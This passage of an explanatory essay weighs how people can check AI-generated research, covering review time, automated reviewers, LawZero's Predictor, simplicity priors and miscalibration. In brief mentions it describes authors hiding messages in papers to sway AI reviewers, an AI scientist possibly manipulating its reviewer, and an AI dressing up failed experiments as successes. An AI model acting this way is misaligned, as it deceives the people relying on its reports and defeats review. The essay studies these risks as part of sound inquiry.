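Comparing a dataset's size with the paper's description might take a few minutes, while reading all the code for a new method could take days. Few published papers report how long such checks take. Gupta and Pruthi call the search for copied ideas time-intensive but don't say how many hours it took, and they think their experts missed some cases for lack of time. Beel and colleagues reported 25 hours, but most of that time went into writing the template rather than checking.

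### Can automated review keep up?

In May 2026, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans" alongside the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, according to Nature Asia. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that nobody can hold an AI system morally responsible for its work, so the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the results. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) questions whether science needs such tools and suggests that they may do more harm than slower research led by people.

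Pennock's argument is about who answers for mistakes, so it would hold even if AI made fewer of them than people. It doesn't require a person to check every line of code, which may soon be impossible. According to 张, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, the FARS system wrote 100 short AI papers in 228 hours in its first run in 2026. If one person needed an eight-hour day to check each paper's code and logs, checking all 100 would take 20 working weeks.

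Sakana's developers built their automated reviewer so that evaluation could keep up with the system's output. Lu and colleagues expect better models to reduce many of the current faults, but warn that some weaknesses, such as confident false statements, could persist. A different automated reviewer gave FARS's papers an average score of 5.05. Human submissions to ICLR 2026 averaged 4.21, and accepted papers averaged 5.39.

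These scores are weak evidence of sound research if the reviewer sees only the manuscript. Automated review is more promising when it covers the whole research record, so Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code. They also point out that people who hid messages in their papers often got better reviews from AI, and that an AI scientist might learn to manipulate its reviewer too, though they didn't test for this.

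People would still have to settle the doubtful cases, and they may become less able to do so. 张 argues that scientists develop judgment through years of doing research. If AI takes over most of that work, fewer people will have the experience to notice its mistakes.

### Errors a predictor would avoid or share

LawZero's Scientist AI would avoid some of these faults because it wouldn't run experiments, so it would have no time limit to edit or dataset to swap. If consequence invariance works as intended, training would give it no incentive to make a failed experiment look like a success. But the people running the experiments could still abandon a difficult method, or ask the Predictor ten questions and report only the best answer.

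Contextualized training data would record who said what, which might help the system recognise an old idea. But the Explainer could still propose that idea in new words without attribution, because a trained network doesn't store a list of the sources behind each output.

Other errors don't depend on whether a system is agentic. *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*, warned that AI could do more harm than good without clear protocols to catch errors. Predictors also need such checks. If laboratories rarely publish failed drug tests, a Predictor trained on the literature may overestimate the chance that a new drug works, even if it reports its estimates truthfully.

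The Predictor's preference for simple theories could also mislead it. If the true theory takes 20 more bits to write down than a false rival, its prior probability is about a million times lower, so the data would have to be more than a million times as likely under the true theory before the Predictor favoured it. That standard may be reasonable in physics, but many biological mechanisms are complicated.

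The remaining worry is miscalibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives many statements a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. Highfield (2026) explains in *How Science Works* that methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty are hard to scale to today's large networks. A new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling estimates how uncertainty about a network's internal weights affects some of its predictions, but nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's false statements. LawZero's approach, averaging over competing theories, is also unproven at scale.

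Overconfidence would be especially harmful in the research cycle because it also affects which experiments the system recommends. In the wheat-fungus example, the buffered-dish experiment has an information gain of 0.53 bits if the enzyme and acidity theories each have a 50% probability. If the Predictor wrongly gave the enzyme theory 99%, the estimated gain would be only about 0.02 bits. The system would then rank the experiment low, even though it is the most likely to expose the mistake.

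Nobody has measured how often the Predictor would make these errors, because no full version exists. A fair test would give it and an agentic system the same research questions with unpublished answers. Researchers would count the hours people spent on each correct result, including time spent running experiments for the Predictor and reading the agent's logs. If a program ran the Predictor's experiments automatically, people would have to check that program's logs too.
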